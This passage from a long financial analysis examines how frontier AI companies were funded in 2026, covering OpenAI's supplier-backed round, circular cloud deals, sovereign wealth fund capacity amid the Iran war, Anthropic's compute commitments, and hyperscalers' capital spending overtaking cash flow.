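AI's share has fallen since then, mostly because no company announced a round on that scale in the third quarter. The largest companies still dominate, but there are more of them. In that quarter 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, together about a third of the world's venture funding. They included the data company Databricks ($5 billion), the AI data centre builder Crusoe ($3.9 billion), and the AI developers Mistral of France and Moonshot AI of China ($3.5 billion each). CB Insights listed a $10 billion OpenAI deal as the quarter's largest, but KPMG's list does not include it. CB Insights may have counted the money twice if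 it was SoftBank's July payment towards the spring round.

### What happened to other start-ups

In the US, funding for start-ups outside AI has not fallen as AI's share has risen, at least since 2023. It should have fallen if AI companies were taking money from other start-ups. The last column below is PitchBook's yearly total minus AI deals, and the final row uses NVCA's percentage for the first nine months of this year.

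| Year | All US venture investment | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $359 billion | $121 billion | $237 billion |
| 2022 | $237 billion | $84 billion | $153 billion |
| 2023 | $166 billion | $71 billion | $96 billion |
| 2024 | $215 billion | $116 billion | $99 billion |
| 2025 | $319 billion | $209 billion | $110 billion |
| January–September 2026 | $516 billion | $427 billion | $89 billion |

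Funding for companies outside AI fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, after interest rates rose and before the largest AI rounds. Since then they have received roughly $100 billion a year, and they are on course for about $119 billion in 2026. AI's share has risen because AI companies received new money on top of this. Funding for other companies might still have recovered further without AI. The definition of an AI company has probably also widened as more software firms build on AI models, which would make the figures in the last column too low.

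The money now reaches fewer companies, though. CB Insights counted about 23,500 deals worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier. In the US, investors put $187.25 billion into rounds from seed (a start-up's first outside money) to Series E, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). That was slightly more than in the same months of 2021, but in little more than half as many deals.

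Founders can still find a first investor fairly easily. PitchBook estimates that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would make 2026 a record year. Raising a Series A, the round after seed, has become harder. Start-ups used to need about $1 million in yearly revenue, but the investment firm DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million, Help Net Security reported. The number of Series A deals has barely changed since early 2025, so more young companies are competing for each one.

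### Who pays for the largest rounds

Venture funds did not supply most of the new money. NVCA estimates that between a quarter and a third of the money US start-ups received in 2025 came from investors outside the venture industry, such as hedge funds, state-owned funds and large companies. It puts the minimum at about $80 billion but thinks the true figure exceeded $100 billion. This outside money explains how start-ups could receive $320 billion in a year when venture funds raised only $67 billion and the funds' committed but uninvested capital stayed flat.

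Outside investors favour the largest deals. In 2025, they joined roughly 30% of deals, which made up 83% of the money invested. In the first half of 2026, they joined deals worth $379.4 billion, or 92% of all US venture investment. That total includes any money venture funds put into the same rounds, so it is an upper limit on what the outside investors themselves contributed.

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Individual investors put in another $3 billion through their banks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026). The remaining $9 billion, or 7% of the round, includes money from Microsoft and the asset manager T. Rowe Price, so venture funds contributed less than that.

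### OpenAI's round of February and March 2026

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the round on 27 February and closed the round on 31 March. The table shows how much each investor promised and how much OpenAI had received by early December.

| Investor | Promised | Terms | Paid | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion at once, $35 billion if OpenAI lists or reaches a technological milestone | $15 billion | Sells it cloud computing |
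| Nvidia | $30 billion | Instalments or hardware credits (accounts differ) | Unclear | Makes most of its chips |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three payments of $10 billion | $30 billion | Partner in data-centre projects |
| Others, including Microsoft | About $12 billion | At the close | About $12 billion | Microsoft sells it cloud computing |

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may depend on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI milestone*, which cited The Information's report on terms still under negotiation. The Decoder (2026) considered a public listing more likely.

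Under this condition, Amazon owes OpenAI another $35 billion if OpenAI does well enough to list, but can keep the money if OpenAI struggles. OpenAI would therefore have the weakest claim to the money when it most needed it. This has already mattered, because OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027 and had trouble selling shares to other investors this autumn.

It is less clear whether Nvidia has paid in cash. Before the deal closed, Reuters reported that Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay in three instalments over the year, but SaaStr's *OpenAI's $122B VC Round Is Vendor Deals, Contingent Capital* later described Nvidia's share as hardware credits. OpenAI could spend cash on salaries or another supplier's chips, but it could use hardware credits only for Nvidia's products.

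OpenAI's $852 billion valuation was the $730 billion pre-money valuation plus the full $122 billion round, including $35 billion that Amazon may never pay. A round on these terms sets OpenAI's share price as firmly as a cash sale would, but gives the company much less money to spend.

Anthropic has done something similar to OpenAI on a smaller scale. Its $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already committed, according to PitchBook, so the headline figure overstated the new money by 30%.

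### SoftBank's part

SoftBank is an investment company that also owns most of the chip designer Arm. Its own businesses do not earn enough to cover payments of this size, so it borrowed the money for OpenAI. SoftBank owes its lenders repayment with interest and bears the risk of owning the shares.

SoftBank has to pay interest every year on the money it borrowed to invest in OpenAI, which pays no dividends. To repay its lenders, it must sell OpenAI shares, sell something else or borrow again. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought this autumn, SoftBank's $30 billion investment would be worth about $44 billion, but it cannot easily turn that gain into cash before OpenAI lists. If OpenAI's valuation fell, SoftBank's debt would stay the same, and lenders would charge more for the next loan or refuse to make it. SoftBank can probably repeat an investment of this size only while OpenAI's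 valuation keeps rising.

### A circular deal, step by step

OpenAI expanded its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, when it announced Amazon's investment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest ever private tech funding round*. The example below uses the $15 billion that Amazon has paid. The spending and cost figures after the first step are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

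1. Amazon sends OpenAI $15 billion and receives shares. Its profit does not change, because it has exchanged one asset for another.
2. OpenAI rents computing power from AWS for $5 billion a year. Over three years, it pays back the full $15 billion.
3. AWS records $5 billion of revenue each year. Chips, buildings and electricity cost it $3 billion, leaving a profit of $2 billion.
4. After three years, Amazon has paid out $15 billion, collected $15 billion and spent $9 billion on providing the service. It has also reported $6 billion of profit, and it still owns the shares.
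5. Another investor buys OpenAI shares at a higher price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Amazon's shares would be worth about $22 billion, and it could report a further gain of $7 billion.

Amazon has in effect bought $15 billion of shares with computing power that cost it $9 billion to provide. A venture fund would have spent the full $15 billion for the same shares. A supplier can therefore afford a higher valuation than an investor that sells nothing to OpenAI, which may be one reason valuations have risen so quickly.

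If Nvidia pays in hardware credits, the loop is shorter because no cash has to move. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia a quarter of its selling price. If Nvidia had chips to spare, providing $30 billion of hardware would cost it only $7.5 billion. When chips are scarce, though, each chip that goes to OpenAI on credit is one Nvidia could have sold to someone else for cash, so the true cost is close to the full $30 billion.

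### Ordinary supplier finance or inflated demand

Suppliers have long helped customers pay. Carmakers run lending businesses, and aircraft manufacturers arrange loans for airlines. A supplier often understands its customer's business better than a bank does and has an extra reason to want the customer to grow. NVCA partly accepts this. It describes a "recycling loop" between cloud companies and AI developers, but says the investments are not fictitious and may let suppliers share in the profits of the companies they serve.

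Demand from end users supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, from customers who did not get their money from Amazon or Nvidia. Computing capacity is also so scarce that Anthropic has paid higher prices for it. If a supplier could sell everything it makes to other buyers, its investment in one customer affects who gets the machines more than how many it sells.

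Critics object that a supplier's sales are not independent evidence of demand when the supplier has funded them. An investor who sees AWS growing quickly may conclude that AI is profitable for its users, when part of the growth came from Amazon's own cash. The supplier's investment and its sales can also fall together. Around 2000, telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new network operators, which used it to buy their equipment. When investors stopped funding the operators, many went bankrupt, and the manufacturers lost both their customers and their loans. Amazon and Nvidia hold shares rather than loans, so a weak year at OpenAI would not put it in default to them, but it would still reduce both the value of their shares and their sales to OpenAI.

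Anthropic has needed its suppliers' investment less than OpenAI has. By mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue was about twice its compute bill, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have bought the same computing power without its suppliers' money. OpenAI recently lost around $13.5 billion in one quarter, so the $15 billion from Amazon covered little more than three months of losses. Without its suppliers, OpenAI would have needed other investors or a smaller compute budget. The charge that supplier investment inflates demand is therefore much stronger for OpenAI, although its own customers still pay a large part of its bills.

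### How much of the money is new

NVCA cites industry estimates that as much as 30% of the money in AI deals involves some form of this recycling. That would be up to $63 billion of the $209 billion that US AI companies raised in 2025. NVCA does not explain how the estimates were made, and "some form" could include deals in which only a little of the money returns to the investor.

Suppliers played a larger part in OpenAI's round. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion, or 66% of it. Investors with no computing power to sell contributed at most the other $42 billion, which came from SoftBank and smaller investors and includes an undisclosed amount from Microsoft. All $42 billion has arrived. It makes up 74% of the cash OpenAI has received from the round, or 48% if Nvidia has also delivered its full $30 billion. Outside investors have therefore supplied a larger share of the cash received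 than of the total promised.

The suppliers' money is not all recycled, either. Amazon earns much of its cash from online shopping and from cloud customers with no connection to AI. When it invests that cash in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it at AWS, the money pays for chips and electricity. In the example above, $9 billion of the $15 billion paid for these. But that $9 billion would also appear in Amazon's own spending on data centres and running costs, so adding that spending to OpenAI's funding would count it twice.

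Suppliers will probably find it harder to keep investing like this. Corporate investors joined only 21.1% of US venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, and PitchBook attributes the decline partly to firms saving cash for their own AI costs. Amazon's capital spending already exceeds the cash from its operations, so any further investment in OpenAI would have to come from its reserves, from borrowing or from money it had planned to spend on data centres. It also has to divide that money between OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold shares to technology companies alongside the November listing.

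If the AI companies' total tripled again by December 2027 and suppliers provided two thirds of the new money, the share they promised in OpenAI's round, the suppliers would have to invest about $600 billion in a year. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are together spending at a rate of about $920 billion a year on data centres and other long-lived assets. Those five and Nvidia would therefore have to invest about 65 cents in AI companies for every dollar the five now spend on their own infrastructure.

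## Sovereign wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds, which belong to states, hold about $15.2 trillion, eleven times as much as US venture funds manage. If the AI companies' total kept tripling, it would not pass that sum until early 2030. Sovereign funds have joined most of the largest AI rounds since 2024, but they can put only a small part of their wealth into private technology companies each year.

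### Where the money comes from

Norway and the Gulf states save part of their oil and gas revenue in sovereign wealth funds. Singapore has two funds: GIC, which invests the government's reserves, and Temasek, which began as the owner of state companies. China Investment Corporation got its first capital from the country's foreign-currency reserves. Governments add money to their funds when they have some to spare and can withdraw it when they run a deficit.

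Sovereign wealth funds' total assets can rise without new cash coming in. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) put the assets of 109 funds at $15.1 trillion in April 2026, almost $2 trillion more than eighteen months earlier. About half of the increase came from growth in existing portfolios, close to $350 billion came from new funds, and the rest came from changes in how the researchers counted. The accounting firm PwC put the total at $15.2 trillion in November and expects it to reach $22.4 trillion by 2030, according to VCCircle's *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will ‘own’ megatrends shaping economy*.

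### Why little of it is free for AI

Most sovereign wealth is in listed shares, bonds and funds that track a market index. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, holds $2.1 trillion, or 14% of the total. It invests almost all of this in listed securities, and its private deals are mostly in property, power grids and wind farms. Little of the money invested this way is available to private companies such as OpenAI.

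Other funds have to invest at home. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has $1.2 trillion of assets but has cut the share it invests abroad from almost 30% to roughly 20%, or about $240 billion. IE University counted 20 PIF deals between July 2024 and December 2025, of which 11 were Saudi projects or joint ventures. Temasek had 41% of its portfolio in Singaporean companies in March 2025.

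Funds also limit how much they hold in any one company. Norway's fund, for example, may not own more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares. Their private deals are usually modest in size. The median deal, including other investors' money, was $450 million for GIC and $170 million for Temasek. The main exception is MGX, an AI investment firm that the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 set up in 2024. Its median deal was $4 billion.

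### How much could go to technology in a year

The data firm Global SWF tracks deals by state-owned investors, which include public pension funds as well as sovereign wealth funds. It counted a record $278 billion of these deals in 2025 (Global SWF, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Middle Eastern and North African funds invested $102 billion, almost 30% of it in technology (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war*, 2026). State investors elsewhere invested $160 billion.

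The five funds that made the most deals in IE University's count are all from the Gulf or Singapore, so a rough estimate can start with those two regions:

1. At the nine-month pace, the Middle Eastern and North African funds would invest $136 billion in 2026.
2. Singapore's funds invested $31 billion in 2025. Adding the same amount again gives $167 billion.
3. If 30% goes to technology, the total is about $50 billion a year.

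That is a third of one percent of sovereign funds' assets, and about 6% of the $900 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would need by December 2027 to keep tripling the capital they have raised. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Technology investment per year | Share of $900 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the direct investments that funds disclosed in 2025 | $18 billion | 2% |
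| Gulf and Singaporean funds, 30% in technology | $50 billion | 6% |
| Gulf and Singaporean funds, 50% in technology | $84 billion | 9% |
| All state investors, including pension funds, 30% in technology | $105 billion | 12% |

The first row comes from *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), the funds' own association. The review also explains the 50% assumption. Technology has made up about a quarter of the funds' direct investment since 2018, while its share of the US stock market has risen to about half. To match the market, the funds would have to double the share they put into technology.

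All four figures overstate the money available to AI companies, because "technology" also covers software firms, chip makers and data centres. Funds could supply more in a single year by selling other assets. Moving 1% of all sovereign wealth into AI companies would raise $152 billion, but most funds would have to change their mandate or strategy to do it, and repeating it every year would make them heavily dependent on AI.

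### The Iran war and oil revenue

The estimate above assumes that Gulf funds keep investing at this year's pace. The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran around the start of March 2026 makes that pace less certain. The Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil and gas, was still severely restricted at the start of December, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026). The International Monetary Fund expects every Gulf economy except Oman's to shrink this year.

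So far, the war has hardly reduced the funds' spending. From March to May, the large Gulf funds invested faster than their average over the five years before the war, according to Global SWF data in Fortune (2026). Only the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) slowed, by about $2 billion a quarter. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reported that Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of the year, almost half of it in the US. By the end of September, even QIA was on course to beat its yearly average for 2020–25.

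Deals take months to negotiate, though, and a fund can keep buying for some time after its government's income falls. Government deficits suggest that investment may slow later. Kuwait had a deficit of $23.1 billion in the year to 31 March, most of it from before the war. That is more than three times the $6.5 billion that EnterpriseAM says its fund invested in 2025. Qatar's deficit had reached $5.8 billion by 30 June. Global SWF thinks Kuwait may withdraw more from its fund and Qatar may draw on QIA for the first time. The assets of the region's funds could then fall for the first time since 2015.

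Saudi Arabia's economy was 3.8% smaller in the third quarter than a year earlier, mainly because oil activity fell by 20.4% (Antena 3, *Emiratele vor să scape complet de dependența de Strâmtoarea Ormuz*). In November an attack hit the Riyadh financial district where PIF has its headquarters (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi Arabia’s Vision 2030 faces a costly war test*). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can at least send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, which matters for AI companies because Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital, is their largest backer in the Gulf.

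The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a US research institute, expects budget pressure to push Gulf governments towards spending at home. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE have promised to invest about $4 trillion in the US, and the institute thinks the Iran war will make these promises harder to keep, according to Madhyamam's *Iran war puts 3 Gulf nations under economic strain* (2026). The institute also says the promises lack clear definitions and deadlines, so it is hard to tell whether a country has kept them.

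### What state investors have spent on AI

The most quoted estimate of state investment in "AI and digitalisation" in 2025 is Global SWF's $66 billion. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of this, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. But Global SWF also reports that AI itself received only $21 billion from state investors in the past six years. Both figures can be right only if most of the $66 billion went to other technology, such as data centres, chips and ordinary software. The IFSWF review supports this reading, with $9.8 billion of disclosed direct investment in digital companies in 2025 and another $8.5 billion in data centres, hardware and power.

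IE University's figure is much higher, at $97.5 billion for information technology over eighteen months. It includes the full value of every deal a sovereign fund joined, such as all $13 billion of Anthropic's September 2025 round, in which GIC and QIA were only two of many investors.

The $66 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of what state investors spend on AI and the infrastructure around it, but the frontier AI companies received only a small part of that money. Their share has probably grown in 2026. In the first nine months, the Middle Eastern and North African funds put about $30 billion into technology, including several AI rounds, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced rounds worth $237 billion. Even if all $30 billion had gone to these three companies, it would have covered only 13% of their rounds.

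IE University makes a stronger claim for sovereign funds, arguing that the largest AI rounds "no longer close without sovereign capital" and that six funds now anchor a market that private venture capital and pension funds can't finance alone. Sovereign funds have taken part in those rounds, but their share of the money is less impressive. In OpenAI's spring round, they contributed far less than Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank.

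### Stakes in frontier AI companies

Funds and companies usually publish the size of a round and the names of investors, but not how much each investor paid. The table lists the documented stakes and is based mainly on IE University's database, the IFSWF review and NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* (2026).

| Investor | Date | Company | Whole round | Investor's own amount |
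|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | November 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion of existing shares | Undisclosed |
| MGX | January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Less than $9 billion |
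| MGX | May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Undisclosed |
| QIA (Qatar) | November 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Undisclosed |
| QIA | September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Undisclosed |
| GIC (Singapore) | September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Undisclosed |
| National Investment Corporation (Kazakhstan) | September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Undisclosed |
| Oman Investment Authority | November 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Undisclosed |
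| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Early 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| A group of UAE investors | November 2026 | OpenAI | Up to $20 billion | Discussed up to $10 billion |

Humain, the AI company that PIF launched in 2025, is the only investor in the table with a published amount. Its xAI investment was due to become SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged, according to Nairametrics. The October 2025 deal was a secondary sale by employees, so OpenAI received no money. The $9 billion limit for MGX in March is the small remainder that MGX and several other investors shared in OpenAI's round, although NDTV describes MGX as one of the round's leaders.

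According to IE University, Temasek's technology deals include the data company Databricks and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. MGX holds shares in OpenAI and has separately committed $7 billion to Stargate, a project to build data centres for the company.

MGX's total spending is also limited. Mubadala and its subsidiaries, including MGX, invested $26.2 billion across all sectors in the first nine months of 2026, and MGX plans to invest around $10 billion a year. It recently closed a $49 billion fund, with much of the money coming from outside investors in Asia, Europe, North America and the Middle East. According to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), Abu Dhabi had not relied on outsiders in this way before. The fund gives MGX more to spend, but it should not be counted as a new pool of state wealth, because some of the money could come from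 pension funds and other institutions that also invest in AI directly.

### OpenAI, the Emirates and computing capacity

The UAE has electricity and land for data centres as well as money to invest, and OpenAI's autumn 2026 round may have drawn on both. According to *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round to tide it over* (Wheatley, 2026), Emirati investors proposed the round to OpenAI in September. In October, Bloomberg reported that MGX and other UAE funds had discussed investing up to $10 billion together (*OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock*, The Business Times, 2026). CNBC then reported that the investment could come with an agreement to give OpenAI more computing capacity from the UAE (The Paypers, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on either report.

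By early November OpenAI had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in government (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The Emirati group joined the round, but neither its final share nor any link to computing capacity is public.

The following example of how such a deal could work assumes that the UAE group invested the full $10 billion and that OpenAI agreed to rent one gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi.

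1. The investors pay OpenAI $10 billion. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, they receive about 0.8% of the company.
2. An Emirati company builds the data centre. At Epoch AI's estimate for a typical site, it pays $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in running costs.
3. To recover its costs over five years, the Emirati company charges OpenAI $8.5 billion a year, before any interest or profit. (The buildings would last longer than five years, so the real rent could be lower.)
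4. After about 14 months, OpenAI has paid $10 billion in rent, as much as the investors paid for their shares. Over five years it pays $42.5 billion.

The $10 billion of equity would cover less than a quarter of the rent. OpenAI would benefit more from having someone else pay $38 billion for the data centre, which would not count towards the capital OpenAI has raised. In return, the Emirates would get shares, a large customer for its electricity and a place in the AI industry. State funds can therefore help AI companies more by building data centres than by buying shares, but OpenAI would still have to pay the rent from revenue or new investment.

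In May 2025, OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. How quickly the site can grow depends partly on the US government, which has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023. In November 2025 the US approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 and Humain. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips use about 70 megawatts. A gigawatt would need about 14 times as many chips, and therefore more export approvals as well as capital.

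### Objections to state money

Critics of these deals worry that a foreign government could gain influence over an important technology. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the firm owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Export controls address the related fear that chips, or the models that run on them, could reach China through the Gulf.

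The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review foreign purchases of American companies and recommend that the president block them. In sensitive technology, its powers extend to small stakes if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. An investor that bought 0.8% of OpenAI without any of these rights would usually fall outside its powers. The rules don't cover informal influence, such as a company's reluctance to offend an investor whose money it expects to need again.

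The US government also has reasons to welcome the money. It wants Gulf states to keep their investment promises, and it accepted MGX as an investor in TikTok's American business when it pushed for the business to split from its Chinese owner. IE University describes MGX as one of the few Gulf state investors that Washington would accept in that deal.

Anthropic first ruled out money from the Middle East on national security and moral grounds, then reversed that decision, Semafor reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a July 2025 memo to staff that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control, and he still opposed building large training data centres in the region. QIA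 invested two months later, and MGX followed in 2026.

Amodei's $100 billion figure equals about two and a half years of technology investment by all Middle Eastern and North African funds at their current rate. Anthropic was unlikely to get more than a fraction of that, and it raised far more from other investors.

OpenAI has Emirati investors and data centre projects in the UAE. It presents its overseas projects as an alternative to AI systems from authoritarian states, mainly China. The UAE is not a democracy either, so this argument depends on the US keeping control of the chips and models sent there.

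A small stake gives an investor more influence when the company has few other sources of money. Anthropic has had ample cash since its listing, so it could refuse a Gulf investor's demands with little harm to itself. OpenAI would find it harder to refuse, because the $10 billion that the Emirati funds discussed would be half of the reduced target for its autumn round.

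## Borrowing for data centres and chips

Most owners of data centres borrow much of the cost, so the Emirates would be unusual if they paid for OpenAI's data centre out of their savings. Owners borrow because lenders can supply far more each year than venture or state funds. US companies with good credit ratings sold a record $1.88 trillion of bonds between January and early November 2026, about nine times what the world's venture funds are on course to raise this year. Frontier AI companies owe very little of this debt. The owners borrow against the companies' promises to rent the machines.

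### Who borrows

*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March 2026. OpenAI spent only $46 million on long-lived assets that quarter, but it had signed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing power. Accountants don't treat these commitments as debt, because OpenAI owes nothing for the computing power until a supplier delivers it.

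Suppliers have to build before they can deliver, and many borrow to do so. Their lenders want to know who will rent the finished data centre and whether the tenant can leave. A take-or-pay commitment reduces the second risk by obliging the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has such a contract with Google. If it promised to spend $100 billion and used only $80 billion of computing power, it would still owe Google the other $20 billion.

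An AI company can't skip this rent in a bad year any more than it could skip interest on a loan.

Anthropic has one large credit line of its own. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay some of its chip rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally cost 9% a year, or about $3.8 billion if Anthropic used the full amount. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, or $5.5 billion, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, so each $1 billion of notes would buy about $1.18 billion of stock. The terms therefore get worse when Anthropic's sales disappoint, which is when it would be most likely to need the credit.

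### Anthropic's commitments

Press reports this autumn gave at least six different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute. Anthropic signed new contracts during that period, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported 29 September | Contracts with six suppliers |
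| Over $600 billion | Later draft, reported 20 October | Signed contracts, without $150 billion under negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune's count from the public filing, 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Other counts from the same filing | Every named contract at its stated minimum, maximum or estimate, including the $125–150 billion |
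| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, 2 November | All signed purchase commitments and leases, without estimated payments that have no fixed amount |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total, 10 November | The same, updated |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists the contracts behind the lowest figure, $518.2 billion: $161.2 billion to lease chips from Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Anthropic said that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts total $413.7 billion, or about 80%, so the cancellable agreements are probably those with xAI and AMD.

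The Wall Street Journal reported the figure of over $600 billion, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) relayed. By the time of the public filing, Anthropic had raised its commitments to Google and Microsoft, and its agreement with xAI (which the filing calls SpaceXAI) had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. The filing also named two more suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts individually, and they total $657 billion without the $125–150 billion estimate. The $150 billion the Journal described as under negotiation is probably the same estimate. Adding $150 billion gives $807 billion, a figure that The Indian Express attributed to a New York Times tally and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* attributed to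 MarketWatch.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses a narrower set of agreements. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News) dates the $417 billion part of the total to the end of 2025. That date is hard to believe, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion then and several of its largest contracts began in 2026.

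Anthropic's own total is higher than the press counts even though it excludes payments without a fixed amount, so it must include more than $230 billion of contracts that have no individual price in the filing. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic put the excluded payments at $150–175 billion. Adding them would raise the November total to $1.05–1.08 trillion.

The share that Anthropic can't cancel also depends on which total is used. Based on the terms Tom's Hardware lists, the firm contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nscale, plus a small part of the Lambda contract, come to about $480 billion. That is 73% of the $657 billion total and 60% of the $807 billion total. The xAI agreement is the largest that Anthropic can leave, and from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

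*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, after the November update, Anthropic must pay the three big cloud companies alone at least $276.2 billion. Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly twice its recent rate of spending on compute, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But many of its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed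 out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Signing these contracts early also saves money, because short-term capacity costs much more than capacity under a contract of several years. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

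### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure.

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' combined operating cash flow and capital spending, using quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%, so spending as a share of cash flow was rising by 38% a year (1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38). At that rate, a company that spends half of its cash flow will spend all of it in just over two years. The group's two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, but Epoch warned that starting the cash-flow fit at a different date moves the crossing by one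 quarter either way.

The forecast was right. In the first nine months of 2026 the five companies generated $542.9 billion and invested $556.9 billion, a shortfall of $14 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, which relayed a Reuters analysis. They generated more than they invested in the first half of the year, so the shortfall arose in the third quarter, when they generated $199 billion and invested $230 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*.

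The dates for individual companies were less accurate.

| Company | Epoch's crossing date | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | About –$6 billion (calculated) |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | –$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |

The figures for the other four come from China National Radio (2026). Meta spent more than it generated a year earlier than its trend predicted, and Alphabet did so two quarters earlier. Alphabet's quarter may not be typical, because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell, but it would still have spent more than it generated without the fine. The $42.4 billion sometimes given as Amazon's shortfall covers twelve months, according to bdnews24's *Amazon sinks as AI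 spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

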